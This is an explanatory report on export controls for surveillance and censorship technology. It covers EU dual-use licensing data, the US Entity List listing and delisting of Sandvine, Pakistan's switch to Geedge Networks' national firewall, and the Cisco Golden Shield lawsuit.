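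The surge in precautionary applications that industry predicted has not appeared in this category. The clause may still have stopped some sales. A company that receives a letter from its authority can drop the deal without applying, and a company that avoids a whole region does not appear in the statistics.

The totals are probably incomplete as well. Human Rights Watch found that only 14 member states had supplied surveillance data for 2022 and for 2023. Sweden's authority told the organisation that it leaves out some information for secrecy reasons.

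### Licences for Azerbaijan and Rwanda

Between November 2024 and February 2026, Human Rights Watch sought the detail missing from the published totals. It sent freedom-of-information requests to the export authorities of all 27 member states, asking for the figures they had given the Commission. Seven states sent documents. Eight authorities, two of them Belgian regional ones, said they had reported no such exports. France did not answer. The rest refused, including Germany, Italy, Spain and Greece, so the results leave out several of the largest exporters.

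Most of the documents were spreadsheets that listed products and destinations separately, so Human Rights Watch had to work out which went together. In 2023, Poland received applications for only one type of product, telecommunications interception systems, and refused none. Rwanda was among the destinations, so a Polish company must have obtained a licence to sell an interception system there.

The Polish ministry confirmed this. It said that several agencies assess the human-rights risk of each export, and that in this case they had identified no risk of such misuse. This conclusion is surprising because, according to Human Rights Watch, the Rwandan government had used the Pegasus spyware against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. Human Rights Watch does not know who the Rwandan buyer was, and the ministry may have had reassuring information about the buyer. But the ministry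 did not explain its reasoning, so outsiders cannot check it.

Bulgaria supplied approval figures, which made the inference easier. They showed that in 2022 it had approved exports of intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan, where the authorities regularly arrest journalists and activists arbitrarily. Researchers had already documented the use of both technologies against journalists and activists there.

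A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) described licensing records from 2018 to 2023. The records listed the exporter as Circles, a company affiliated with NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus. Its licences covered interception systems, monitoring software and other products for 15 countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The customers included intelligence services, police and military bodies. The records show that Circles had permission to export, but not whether it shipped anything, and some of them predate the 2021 regulation.

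The Bulgarian ministry told Human Rights Watch that it does not allow exports that conflict with the country's human-rights commitments and has "zero tolerance for abuses". It cited commercial secrecy when asked about Azerbaijan. Circles did not reply. The Record's *Bulgaria allowed surveillance tech firm to sell to repressive regimes* quotes the Commission's answer that member states are "solely responsible" for licensing decisions.

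Neither case has much to do with the dispute over Article 5. Interception systems and intrusion software are on the control list, so the exporters knew that they needed licences, and they applied. The controls worked as intended until officials approved the applications. Neither a broader nor a clearer catch-all clause would have changed that.

Human Rights Watch's Swedish example concerns MSAB, a company whose tools get past a phone's passcode and copy its contents. Commercial trade data show exports to India every year from 2023. The Swedish authority explained that such tools may fall outside the definition of cyber-surveillance items because they are not specially designed for covert surveillance. Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that Indian authorities had misused MSAB's products. Its objection here is that the EU's human-rights controls on surveillance may not apply to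 such tools.

| Case | Product | What happened | What could change the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bulgaria to Azerbaijan | On the control list | Officials approved it | A stricter test for granting licences |
| Poland to Rwanda | On the control list | Officials approved it | A stricter test for granting licences |
| Sweden to India | Possibly outside the surveillance definition | Perhaps no human-rights review as a surveillance item | A wider definition |

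Website-blocking equipment resembles the Swedish case, but even less is known about it. Its exporters mostly do not need a licence, so there are no applications to count and no officials' decisions to request.

A stricter licensing test could require officials to refuse a licence where there is a substantial risk of abuse, as rights groups asked during the negotiations. Human Rights Watch argues that the present duty to "consider" the destination's record is too weak. The EU's rules on arms exports require refusal where there is a clear risk of internal repression, but the dual-use regulation only requires officials to take those rules into account. Even a firm duty would depend on how officials judged the risk, and the Polish ministry says it found none.

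### The evaluation that began in 2026

The regulation requires the European Commission to evaluate it. The Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) announced on 25 June that the evaluation had begun. The Commission planned to open a public consultation in the first half of July, with separate consultations for specialists, and to look for shortcomings in the whole system of dual-use controls. The announcement does not propose changing Article 5.

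Human Rights Watch wants the Commission to use the evaluation to strengthen companies' duty to investigate. It also wants governments to report every licence application, for both listed and unlisted technology, including the exporter, the end user, the value, the decision and the reasons. The Commission could change its reporting guidelines fairly quickly, since they are not binding law. A new definition of cyber-surveillance items, or a duty to refuse licences, would need a legislative proposal and the agreement of the Parliament and the member states, which took more than four and a half years last time.

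## The US Entity List and Sandvine, 2024

An EU official who wants to stop a sale of unlisted deep packet inspection (DPI) equipment has to show that the product is a cyber-surveillance item, whereas American officials can act against the company that makes it by adding that company to the Entity List. In February 2024 they listed Sandvine, a Canadian DPI vendor whose equipment Egypt's government was using to block news. Within eight months Sandvine had new owners and a plan to leave 56 countries, and the United States had removed it from the list.

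### What an entry does

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, officials can list a party only if they have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so now, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is much easier to meet than proof of a crime, and the party need not have broken any export rule. The regulation gives examples, such as supporting terrorism or obstructing a US inspection, but officials can also list parties for other conduct. They cannot list US persons, including companies organised under US law.

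The End-User Review Committee decides which companies are on the Entity List. Its members come from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any of these agencies can propose a company, and the committee normally votes within 30 days. A majority is enough to add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to more senior bodies and finally to the president.

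The committee also sets the terms of each entry. Anyone supplying Sandvine needed a licence for "all items subject to the EAR", which includes EAR99 items as well as those on the control list. Officials reviewed applications under a presumption of denial. According to BIS, the exceptions that often let exporters ship without a licence are almost never available for listed parties.

The licence requirement applies when the listed company is the buyer, a middleman, the recipient or the end user, but not when it is only the seller. The hypothetical transactions below involve a Canadian DPI vendor listed on the same terms as Sandvine.

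| Transaction | Does the entry require a licence? |
| --- | --- |
| A Texas company sells the vendor ordinary servers | Yes |
| A Dubai trader resells American processors to the vendor | Yes |
| An American phone company sends a faulty device back to the vendor for repair | Yes |
| An American phone company buys the vendor's software | No |
| The vendor sells its own software to an Egyptian ministry | No |

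Sandvine's Entity List entry cut the company off from American supplies for all its business, including equipment meant for phone companies in democracies. The entry did not require Sandvine to get US approval before selling another filter to Egypt. Such a sale might have needed a US licence if the filter contained enough controlled American technology, but that was already true before the listing.

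An Entity List entry covers the companies it names. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended coverage to any company at least half owned by listed parties, then suspended the change in November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027.

A company on the Entity List can ask the committee in writing to remove it. BIS created this right in 2008, in the same rule that widened the reasons for listing. BIS may remove a company that has stopped the activities that led to its listing and is unlikely to resume them, or that no longer poses a significant risk. The export regulations allow no appeal if the committee refuses.

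### Human rights as a reason for listing

In March 2023 BIS amended section 744.11 to state that US foreign policy interests include protecting human rights throughout the world. BIS said it was only confirming its existing position, and the record mostly supports this. Its Entity List rules of 2012 and 2014 had already mentioned human-rights abuse. In 2022, in a case brought by the Chinese textile company Changji Esquel, a federal appeals court held that listing human-rights violators "falls comfortably within" the Commerce Department's powers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *The Department of Commerce Enhances Focus on Human Rights*, reads the amendment as confirming that human-rights violations can be the sole basis for a listing.

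BIS added eleven parties in the same rule. It listed the Nicaraguan National Police for its own abuses, and five companies for selling, procuring or servicing military equipment for Burma's regime. A supplier could therefore be listed for what its customer did, as Sandvine was a year later.

US officials also consider human rights when an American exporter applies for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.7 Crime control and detection* covers police equipment such as fingerprint computers. Officials generally favour these exports unless there is civil disorder in the region or a risk that someone will use the items to violate human rights. A rule of October 2020 extended this human-rights review to items controlled for almost any other reason, according to Global Compliance News. The review now applies to a listed web filter such as Blue Coat's if the filter needs a licence.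 But section 742.7 does not require a licence for such a filter, so even under the present policy there would have been no human-rights review before Blue Coat's supposed sales to Iraq.

The United States and several allies launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative in December 2021. On 30 March 2023 the United States and more than 20 other governments endorsed the initiative's voluntary code of conduct, agreeing to consider human rights when reviewing exports of dual-use technology and to share information about misuse. The code created no licence requirements. Canada endorsed it, but the United States took the public action against Sandvine, an Ontario company.

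### How the evidence about Sandvine came out

Sandvine sold equipment that phone and internet companies used to classify and manage traffic. Francisco Partners, a private-equity firm in San Francisco, bought it in 2017 and combined it with another DPI vendor, Procera Networks, in a deal worth $444 million.

Researchers found the first strong evidence by studying network traffic, without access to the devices that were altering it. In *Bad Traffic* (2018), Citizen Lab reported that devices on a Turkish network were tampering with the connections of people in Turkey and Syria. Hundreds of users who tried to download ordinary programs got copies containing spyware. Similar devices in Egypt sent users to advertising and cryptocurrency-mining pages and blocked news and human-rights sites. The forged packets had distinctive quirks, and the researchers found the same quirks when they bought a second-hand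 PacketLogic device, a Sandvine product, and tested it in a laboratory. Sandvine disputed the findings.

The device used a function called redirection, which answers a request for one page by sending the user to another. Operators need it for harmless purposes, such as sending subscribers with unpaid bills to the billing page.

Reporters identified who had bought the equipment, which could not be determined from the traffic. Bloomberg's *US Blacklists Sandvine for Censorship, Web Monitoring in Egypt* reports that a state-controlled internet agency in Belarus used Sandvine equipment in August 2020 to block social media, messaging apps and news sites during protests over a disputed presidential election. Rights groups and US senators complained, and Sandvine said it would no longer work with Belarus. Later that year, Bloomberg reported that governments had used the company's equipment for censorship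 in more than a dozen countries. Sandvine's customers included governments in Egypt, Eritrea, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan.

In September 2023, Bloomberg reported that Sandvine's sales in Egypt exceeded $30 million. The buyers included the state-owned Telecom Egypt, Vodafone Egypt, the defence ministry and the telecoms regulator. The same month, Citizen Lab described attempts to install Predator, a commercial spyware product, on the iPhone of Ahmed Eltantawy, a former member of parliament who had announced that he would run for president. When he visited certain unencrypted websites over his Vodafone Egypt connection, a device on the network, apparently Sandvine's, redirected his phone towards the spyware.

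### Eight months on the list

The listing took effect on 27 February 2024, the day the notice appeared in the Federal Register (2024). BIS did not have to invite comments first. The only reason BIS gave was that Sandvine supplied DPI technology to the Egyptian government, which used it in "mass web-monitoring and censorship" to block news and to target political actors and human rights activists. The notice listed Sandvine's offices in Canada, India, Japan, Malaysia, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates.

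The notice does not specify a model, speed or software feature. The committee also did not have to determine which of Sandvine's Egyptian customers used their equipment to manage congestion and which used it for censorship. Licensing individual DPI sales is so hard because it requires making that distinction.

Sandvine's products relied on parts from American companies such as Dell, and two former employees told Bloomberg that the listing would probably be a major blow. They seem to have been right. By September, Bloomberg's *Sandvine to Exit Dozens of Countries, Replace CEO in Revamp* (2024) described Sandvine as in crisis, unable to get crucial American components and struggling to win new clients. Francisco Partners had said in August that it no longer owned the company. Bloomberg's sources said that some of Sandvine's lenders had taken it over in a restructuring.

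In a plan that Sandvine's successor, AppLogic Networks, still publishes, the new owners admitted that governments had misused the products and that the company's earlier responses were insufficient. Sandvine said it had left 32 countries and would leave 24 more, ending service on 31 March 2025 for Egyptian government customers and on 31 December 2025 for other affected customers. The company also promised a new chief executive, a human-rights adviser to the board, a committee to vet business decisions, and 1 percent of future profits for organisations that protect internet freedom or remedy digital abuses.

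Sandvine chose all the countries that the Economist Intelligence Unit's 2023 Democracy Index classed as non-democratic. In effect, it imposed its own embargo, which had the usual faults of embargoes. A private phone company in one of those countries lost its supplier even if it had only used the equipment to manage congestion. A customer in a democracy could still misuse the equipment, as Rand Hammoud of the digital-rights group Access Now pointed out.

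On 21 October 2024 the US government removed Sandvine from the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024) cites the withdrawals, the new leadership, the vetting committee and closer ties with civil society, and says the Commerce and State departments will closely monitor the company's progress. A Commerce official called the case "a clear example" of how the list can shape corporate behaviour in favour of human rights.

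Egypt was among the 24 countries that Sandvine had not yet left. When the United States removed the company from the Entity List, Sandvine was still serving the government whose conduct had led to the listing, and had more than five months of service to go. The committee could have concluded that Sandvine no longer posed a significant risk, which is enough for removal under section 744.11, but BIS did not say which ground it relied on. A practical argument for acting early was that a company that cannot buy parts may collapse before it keeps its promises.

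In *Proceed with caution* (2024), Access Now welcomed the reforms but objected that Sandvine was removed from the list about a month after a press release. It wanted a probation period with regular public reports, and a return to the list if Sandvine failed to comply. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2024) joined 27 other organisations and experts in asking Sandvine to compensate or otherwise help the people it had harmed. Nora Younis, who edits the blocked Egyptian news site Al-Manassa, asked, "Where is the apology to the Egyptian people?"

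### AppLogic Networks and the dispute over Egypt

In early 2025 Sandvine went through insolvency proceedings in Canada and sold its operations to newly formed companies, as Sandvine (2025) announced that February. The business emerged on 3 March as AppLogic Networks. In January 2026 AppLogic Networks' *Putting Business Integrity into Action* reported that the old Sandvine corporation had completed its exit from "over 20 non-democracies" on 31 December 2025. That is consistent with the promised 24 but does not confirm the number, and the statement does not name the countries.

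In February 2026, Access Now, CPJ, Al-Manassa and eight other organisations said in an open letter, *Addressing human rights abuses and attacks on press freedom* (Access Now, 2026), that Egypt still blocked at least 630 websites. They asked AppLogic to prove its withdrawal and help those harmed. AppLogic Networks (2026) replied eight days later.

| What the letter asked for | What AppLogic replied |
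| --- | --- |
| Evidence of a complete exit from Egypt | Gave the exit dates, without documents |
| A report on equipment still in Egypt and how it is being disabled | Neither AppLogic nor Sandvine does business or owns hardware there |
| A plan for talking to Egyptian groups and media | Open to dialogue; Access Now had cancelled a meeting in October 2025 |
| An update on other repressive countries | Sandvine has left more than 20 non-democracies |
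| Proof of the 1 percent donation | It has made a first donation, to an unnamed global organisation |

The answer about hardware leaves out the most important equipment, the devices already sold. Telecom Egypt and the other buyers would normally own these devices, so they could all stay on after Sandvine left. A rule that blocks a newspaper by name can keep working even without updates.

Egypt could have bought other products, so the continued blocking does not prove that it still uses Sandvine's. The letter's Zawia3 case deserves more attention than either side has given it. Egypt blocked the Brussels-based news site on 20 February 2025, after the United States had removed Sandvine from the list but more than a month before the company's service to Egyptian government customers was due to end. Nobody has shown publicly whose equipment did the blocking.

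The two sides also disagree about who refused to meet. According to the letter, AppLogic cancelled a planned discussion with Egyptian groups at the last minute, citing staff safety. AppLogic has promised 1 percent of annual profits or $25,000, whichever is larger. Because the company has just emerged from insolvency, the sum may be close to $25,000, which is very little compared with $30 million of sales in Egypt.

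AppLogic has changed its product as well as whom it sells to. It says that buyers need a separate software licence for blocking, for redirection and for seeing subscribers' identities in clear text. A buyer with the blocking licence can still block newspapers as well as malware, but the company can refuse the licence to customers it distrusts. AppLogic also says that, where possible, its products now mark redirected traffic so that outsiders can recognise the product and identify the customer. If the marks are reliable, researchers may no longer need to buy a second-hand device and test it in a laboratory.

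### Whether the listing worked

The strongest evidence that the listing changed Sandvine's conduct comes from comparing 2024 with 2020. In 2020, news reports, rights groups and senators persuaded Sandvine to leave Belarus. After the listing, it decided to leave every country that a published index classed as non-democratic. Some of the first 32 exits may predate the listing, since the company gave no dates for them, but the Egyptian withdrawal is plainly a result of it. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, which had documented the abuses, told Bloomberg that the American approach "packs a punch". Even Access Now credits the list with motivating the reforms. Officials achieved this without a technical definition of a censorship device, which neither Wassenaar nor the EU has managed to write.

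The listing came almost six years after *Bad Traffic* and more than three years after Bloomberg's investigation. The law does not explain the delay, because the standard of proof is low and BIS had been citing human-rights abuse in its Entity List rules since 2012. Egypt had years to buy and install the equipment, and a listing cannot remove equipment already installed.

The method also suited Sandvine unusually well. The company depended on American parts, an American investment firm owned it, and its customers included phone companies in democracies, which could easily switch suppliers. A vendor that builds its devices from Chinese parts and sells mainly to governments would lose much less from a listing. Customers can switch to such a vendor, as Pakistan did when it replaced Sandvine equipment in its national firewall.

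Outsiders cannot check how well the promises have been kept. AppLogic says it supports Sandvine's periodic reports to the US government, but the reports are not public. The Business & Human Rights Centre published Tate's *AppLogic Networks responds to investor guide on high-risk technologies* (2026), a reply from the company's ethics chief, and noted that AppLogic had not answered all of the Centre's questions.

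AppLogic argues that it is the only networking vendor to have confined itself to democracies, and that its withdrawal from Egypt reduces risk. Marwa Fatafta responds in Access Now's *From Sandvine To AppLogic Networks* that the reforms "have largely remained at the level of public statements". No one has produced evidence of a new sale to a censor, so the company has the better case on where it now sells. The critics are more persuasive about Egypt, where the listing ended a supplier's business but no public evidence shows that it unblocked any news sites.

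### Use of the list since 2025

The threat of a new listing may be weaker than Access Now hoped when it asked for probation. AppLogic says it is based in the United States, and if it is organised under US law, BIS cannot put it on the Entity List. BIS could still list a foreign subsidiary or control the company's exports directly.

BIS does not appear to have listed another network-equipment vendor for censorship since 2025. It still has the power to do so, and copies of the regulations on CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* page show that the committee's voting rules were unchanged in August 2026. Recent additions have been for other reasons. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reported that in November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six other firms in South-East Asia because of a significant risk that they would divert advanced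 computing products to unauthorised users.

Diplomacy can also stop a listing after the committee stage. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the list, including the AI developer DeepSeek, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Some members of Congress still want to use the list against companies that sell hacking services. Techdirt's *entity list* page reported that in September 2026 lawmakers asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to add Appin, an Indian hack-for-hire firm.

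## Pakistan's national firewall and the replacement of a Western vendor

Sandvine left Pakistan, a large censorship customer, in 2023, before the United States put the company on the Entity List. That year, the Chinese company Geedge Networks rebuilt Pakistan's national firewall with new software and some of Sandvine's old equipment. Both companies left traces, so outsiders can see in unusual detail what a government did when its Western supplier withdrew.

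### Shipping records and leaked files

Amnesty International, the digital-forensics group InterSecLab and several newspapers published their findings in September 2025, after a year of joint work. For the older system, Amnesty relied on earlier research and on commercial trade databases, which compile shipping records. Such records can show that a Canadian company sent network equipment to a Pakistani firm that works for the government, but not what the firm did with it.

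For the newer system, the partners had more than 100,000 leaked internal Geedge documents. GFW Report's *Geedge & MESA Leak* calls this the largest document leak about China's Great Firewall, the national censorship system. According to IJ4EU's description of the journalists' work, the files included records from Geedge's task tracker (Jira) and internal wiki (Confluence). Most of the text was in Chinese and much of it was in screenshots, so the team had to translate the files and make them searchable. InterSecLab gave technical support and published its own analysis, *The Internet Coup*.

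Engineers' working notes are good evidence because nobody wrote them for outsiders. The partners could also check some of them. Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025), a slide presentation of the findings, says that open sources confirmed meetings mentioned in the leak, and that servers in the Pakistani screenshots look like a model in the shipping records. The leak is now public, and *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove, Walker and colleagues, 2026) examines the firewall's code.

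### From Sandvine to Geedge

In 2018, the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA) invited bids for a Web Monitoring System meant to search the web for keywords and block "immoral" content. Amnesty International says the search function never worked well, but the blocking did. Coda Story, a news site, reported in 2019 that the system used Sandvine technology supplied through a Pakistani company, Inbox Business Technologies. Amnesty found that two more Pakistani companies, SN Skies and A Hamson, had received Sandvine shipments.

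Geedge's co-founder, Fang Binxing, is known in China as the "father of the Great Firewall". The company's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, can scan, filter or block almost all of a country's internet traffic once the big telecom operators have installed it, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* reports that in Pakistan it can inspect up to two million connections at once. The gateway can block virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted tunnels that people use to get around censorship. It can also record which phone and SIM card visited which website, read unencrypted emails, and insert spyware into unencrypted web traffic.

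According to a leaked status document of 8 December 2023, the system was at four points in the network, including two telephone exchanges and a landing station for undersea cables, and had 650,000 web addresses on its list.

The old hardware made the change easier, because early versions of the new firewall ran partly on Sandvine's equipment and Geedge reused traffic taps from the first system. A Hamson, one of the companies that had received Sandvine's shipments, helped install and maintain the new firewall. Sandvine's successor, AppLogic Networks, told The Globe and Mail for *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025) that it was not aware of Geedge and that any reused hardware was off-the-shelf equipment without "any special capability that is unique to Sandvine's solution".

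That is plausible. If the machines were ordinary computers, Sandvine's departure left Pakistan with hardware on which another company could install its own software.

### Taps, licences and servers

The reports name several suppliers besides Sandvine and Geedge, and most of them made parts that have many other uses.

Niagara Networks, an American company, makes devices that copy the traffic on a fibre-optic cable and combine the copies for inspection. Banks and hospitals use such taps to watch their own networks for faults and intruders. Niagara told Reuters (RNZ, 2025) that it follows US export rules, sells only tapping and aggregation equipment, and does not know the end users or how they use its products.

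The servers came from New H3C, a Chinese manufacturer. ELINC China, a subsidiary of the state-owned China Electronics Corporation, shipped them to a Pakistani firm called ELC Solutions. Some of the software was also ordinary, since early versions of Geedge's operating system were based on CentOS, a free version of Linux.

France's Thales supplied Sentinel, which software companies use to stop customers from running programs they haven't paid for. Geedge used it to make its software expire when a subscription ended. According to Amnesty's slides, Geedge's machines won't operate without it. Thales confirmed that Geedge was a client but said that the Chinese software did not rely on its product to function and that it had "nothing to do with the surveillance function", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investigation reveals that a Chinese company is allegedly exporting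 censorship technologies* (2025).

According to a note from the leak, the licence on site in Pakistan expired on 21 October 2023 and the system kept authenticating and running, which supports Thales on a narrow point. Lantern (2026) published the note in a collection of findings that an AI model extracted from the files, so it is more a lead than an established finding. Whether or not the note is accurate, Geedge chose Sentinel to protect its revenue and could presumably have written or bought an alternative.

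Amnesty also investigated a separate wiretapping system, the Lawful Intercept Management System (LIMS), which lets Pakistan's armed forces and its main spy agency read messages and locate phones. The German company Utimaco makes the LIMS software. Datafusion, in the United Arab Emirates, sells the monitoring centres where officers see the results. The company grew out of the monitoring business that Nokia Siemens Networks sold in 2009. It told Amnesty that it sells only to law enforcement and does not make LIMS.

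### Which controls could have reached the sales

Neither the European Union nor the United States had an embargo on Pakistan that covered this equipment, so the table omits embargoes. The last column covers the case where BIS had put the buyer on the Entity List before the sale.

| Product | Control-list entry for surveillance | EU human-rights catch-all | US listing of the buyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
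| Sandvine's filtering system (Canada) | Probably not | No, not an EU export | Only if US rules covered the product |
| Geedge's firewall (China) | Perhaps, but China is outside Wassenaar | No, not an EU export | Only if US rules covered the product |
| Niagara's taps (United States) | Probably not | No, not an EU export | Yes |
| New H3C's servers (China) | No | No, not an EU export | Only if US rules covered the product |
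| Thales's licensing software (France) | No | No, not designed for surveillance | Only if US rules covered the product |
| Utimaco's interception software (Germany) | Perhaps | Perhaps, since September 2021 | Only if US rules covered the product |

Geedge's firewall fits the international control-list entry for internet surveillance systems much better than the other complete firewall does. It links website visits to a person's phone and reads emails, and it might meet the whole definition if it can also map people's contacts. But Geedge is in a country that does not belong to the group that wrote the list.

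Utimaco's software is the only product in the table that the EU clause might plausibly cover, because its main purpose is interception. It is unknown whether German officials ever reviewed the sales. Amnesty says the German government refused to answer questions in parliament about export licences for Utimaco and Datafusion.

Unlike the other controls, a US listing could have covered the taps. If BIS had listed the PTA, or a contractor such as A Hamson, Niagara would have needed a licence to supply it with even the plainest device. Officials would have had to act early, though. *Sombras de control* (2025), the Spanish summary of Amnesty International's report, dates American companies' part in the censorship trade from 2021, and by 2023 Geedge could use taps that were already in the country. A transfer to a listed party inside Pakistan could still need a US licence, but a Pakistani contractor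 seems very unlikely to apply for one.

### What a component maker can find out

Niagara told Amnesty that "oftentimes we do not know the end customers", and that its products go mainly to the financial, health-care and energy markets. This is believable for a company that sells through resellers. A tap does the same thing at a bank as at a cable landing station, and it needs no customisation that would reveal that it was going to a landing station.

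Niagara may have had one clue, because Amnesty's slides seem to say that Datafusion once shipped Niagara equipment. If Datafusion bought it directly, Niagara could have learned in a few minutes that its customer sold monitoring centres to police and intelligence agencies. But Niagara would not have known to look into Datafusion if the sale went through a distributor.

Thales was in a different position because Geedge itself was its client. Anyone who looked up Geedge's founder would have learned what he was famous for. But license-management software has no particular role in censorship, and refusing to supply it would have deprived Geedge of a component it could replace fairly easily.

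Hioe (2026) reported in April on a new InterSecLab study of ADLINK, a Taiwanese hardware company that had more reason to ask questions than the supplier discussed earlier. The study found that ADLINK supplied Geedge with 1,708 CSA-7400 network appliances in 2019 and 2020, and that these went to Kazakhstan for surveillance and censorship. Part of the evidence comes from device addresses in Geedge's files. The first digits of a network device's address identify its manufacturer, and a public register shows that the digits in these files belong to ADLINK.

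ADLINK called the product a general-purpose platform. The Taiwanese commentary *編輯觀察:台灣對 MADLink 報告的後續反應* (2026) explains that InterSecLab responded by pointing to ADLINK's own website, which marketed the product as a carrier-grade appliance for DPI and firewalls. That doesn't prove that ADLINK knew about Kazakhstan, since a Chinese security company could have wanted the appliances for customers in China. But a maker that sells 1,708 DPI appliances to one firm can reasonably ask where they are going, unlike a maker whose network tap passes through two resellers.

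Most of these sales could have gone ahead even if the exporters had known more about the firewall. The EU clause excludes general-purpose components regardless of what the exporter knows. US rules have no general licence requirement for unlisted goods that a buyer will use for censorship, so an American company that knew everything about the firewall could still have shipped its taps unless BIS had listed a party to the sale or written to the company to require a licence.

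### Whether Pakistan ended up with less censorship

It did not. Pakistan had a working firewall before Sandvine left and a more capable one afterwards. The harder question is whether the departure at least made censorship slower, dearer or worse than it would otherwise have been, which is what defenders of such pressure usually claim. (The pressure here was public scrutiny, since Sandvine left before its US listing.)

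The Globe and Mail reports that Geedge replaced Sandvine quickly, and the December 2023 document shows the new system at several sites by the end of that year. But Geedge may have been preparing for much longer. Another of Lantern's machine-extracted findings is a code change dated 22 October 2021 for "P19", apparently Geedge's internal name for the Pakistani project. If the date and the label are right, they could mean that a replacement takes about two years to develop, which would help the defenders, or that Pakistan was planning to change suppliers whatever Sandvine did, which would make the case nearly irrelevant to them.

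The price is uncertain because the PTA held no public tender for the new system. Amnesty cites media reports that the government redirected an initial five billion rupees, about $18 million, from a research fund in November 2023. The money was for a broader "digital information infrastructure" initiative, so the firewall may have cost less, or more if other payments followed. That sum is unlikely to deter a government that wants a national firewall.

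Pakistan's internet slowed sharply in 2024, and many people blamed the new firewall. The Week's *Pakistan 'gaslighting' citizens over sudden internet slowdown* relays a prediction that the economy could lose up to $300 million. Nobody has established that the firewall caused the slowdown. If it did, and the prediction was right, the human-rights measure would be a doubtful success, because the losses would have fallen largely on the people it was meant to protect.

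Quality improved, which counts against the defenders' argument. An analyst at Psiphon, which makes a tool for getting around censorship, told The Globe and Mail that internet providers used to buy off-the-shelf filters and only load a list of banned sites, whereas now a government pays a company like Geedge to bring in a team and install the system on the providers' networks. The Jamestown Foundation adds that Geedge's updates give its foreign customers new features, so the product keeps improving after the sale.

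None of this shows that Sandvine should have stayed, since it would have been helping to block news and political speech, and a Western vendor might also have sold Pakistan a better system. Geedge was also growing without help from departing competitors. According to The Globe and Mail, it gave Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar capabilities they had not had before, and it appears to have filled a gap left by a Western company only in Pakistan. The leak also shows government customers in three Chinese regions and an unidentified foreign client labelled A24.

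### Pressure on Geedge and its suppliers

In Myanmar, Geedge's equipment was in the data centres of Frontiir, an internet provider that had received investment from Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that Frontiir denied helping with censorship or surveillance. Unlike Pakistan, Myanmar is under an EU embargo on monitoring equipment, so a European company that supplied parts for use there would face a legal question that did not arise with the sales to Pakistan.

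The German and Canadian export authorities acknowledged Amnesty's letters about its findings but did not answer its questions. The US Commerce Department and the French economy ministry had not replied by the time of publication. Geedge and China's foreign ministry did not answer the journalists.

Justice For Myanmar's *Report reveals how China’s Geedge Networks and Myanmar telecoms companies are enabling* calls for sanctions on Geedge and its leaders. Adding Geedge to the Entity List would cut it off from American parts, and might lead suppliers such as Thales and ADLINK to stop selling to it even where US law did not require them to. Listing would probably hurt Geedge less than it hurt Sandvine, because Geedge sells mainly to governments and its new servers in Pakistan were Chinese.

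The first Trump administration blacklisted CEIEC, a subsidiary of China Electronics Corporation that, according to Amnesty, had exported firewall technology to Venezuela. ELINC, which shipped the servers to Pakistan, is another subsidiary of the same corporation.

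## Cisco and the Golden Shield: civil liability in the United States

Licensing officers have to predict what a buyer will do with network equipment, while a court hearing a damages claim can examine what the buyer did, what the vendor knew and how the vendor helped. The court doesn't need a technical parameter to do this. The best-known American attempt to use liability this way was a suit against Cisco Systems, a California maker of routers and switches, over China's Golden Shield, a police surveillance network. The suit began in May 2011, and the US Supreme Court ruled for Cisco in June 2026, before any trial.

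### What the plaintiffs said Cisco did

Falun Gong is a religious movement that spread across China in the 1990s. The Chinese authorities outlawed its organisations in 1999, and the US State Department began reporting the detention and torture of its followers that year. The plaintiffs were followers or their relatives, most of them Chinese nationals. They said Cisco had helped to build the Golden Shield, and the police had used it to find the followers and then abused them.

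No court has decided whether the plaintiffs' allegations against Cisco are true. Cisco asked for the suit to be dismissed at the outset, and at that stage American judges assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decide only whether the law would offer a remedy. The account below is the plaintiffs', which Judges Berzon and Christen (2023) took as true for the purposes of an appeal in *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc*.

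Chinese officials wanted a system that could identify Falun Gong followers from their internet use, but Chinese companies could not yet build one. In 2001 the police chose Cisco to submit a high-level design, and the company later won several contracts. According to the plaintiffs, its engineers in San Jose designed a database system that police across China could use. They also studied how followers behaved online and used the patterns to build a library of "signatures" for recognising followers. The system kept a file on each known or suspected follower, including family, contacts and records of interrogations. Cisco allegedly added Falun Gong signatures to its regular software upgrades and trained officers of the police and of Office 610, the Communist Party body set up to suppress the movement.

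The plaintiffs built their case on the Falun Gong software. Their lawyers' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (Crawford-Boyd, Shah, Marsh and colleagues, 2011) also listed "standard features and products" among what Cisco supplied. The Human Rights Law Foundation (2021), which represented the plaintiffs, called the result "a custom-made system for religious persecution".

A signature for followers of a banned religion, unlike one for a messaging app, has hardly any use except finding them. If the plaintiffs were right, Cisco's product contained evidence of its purpose that an ordinary router lacks.

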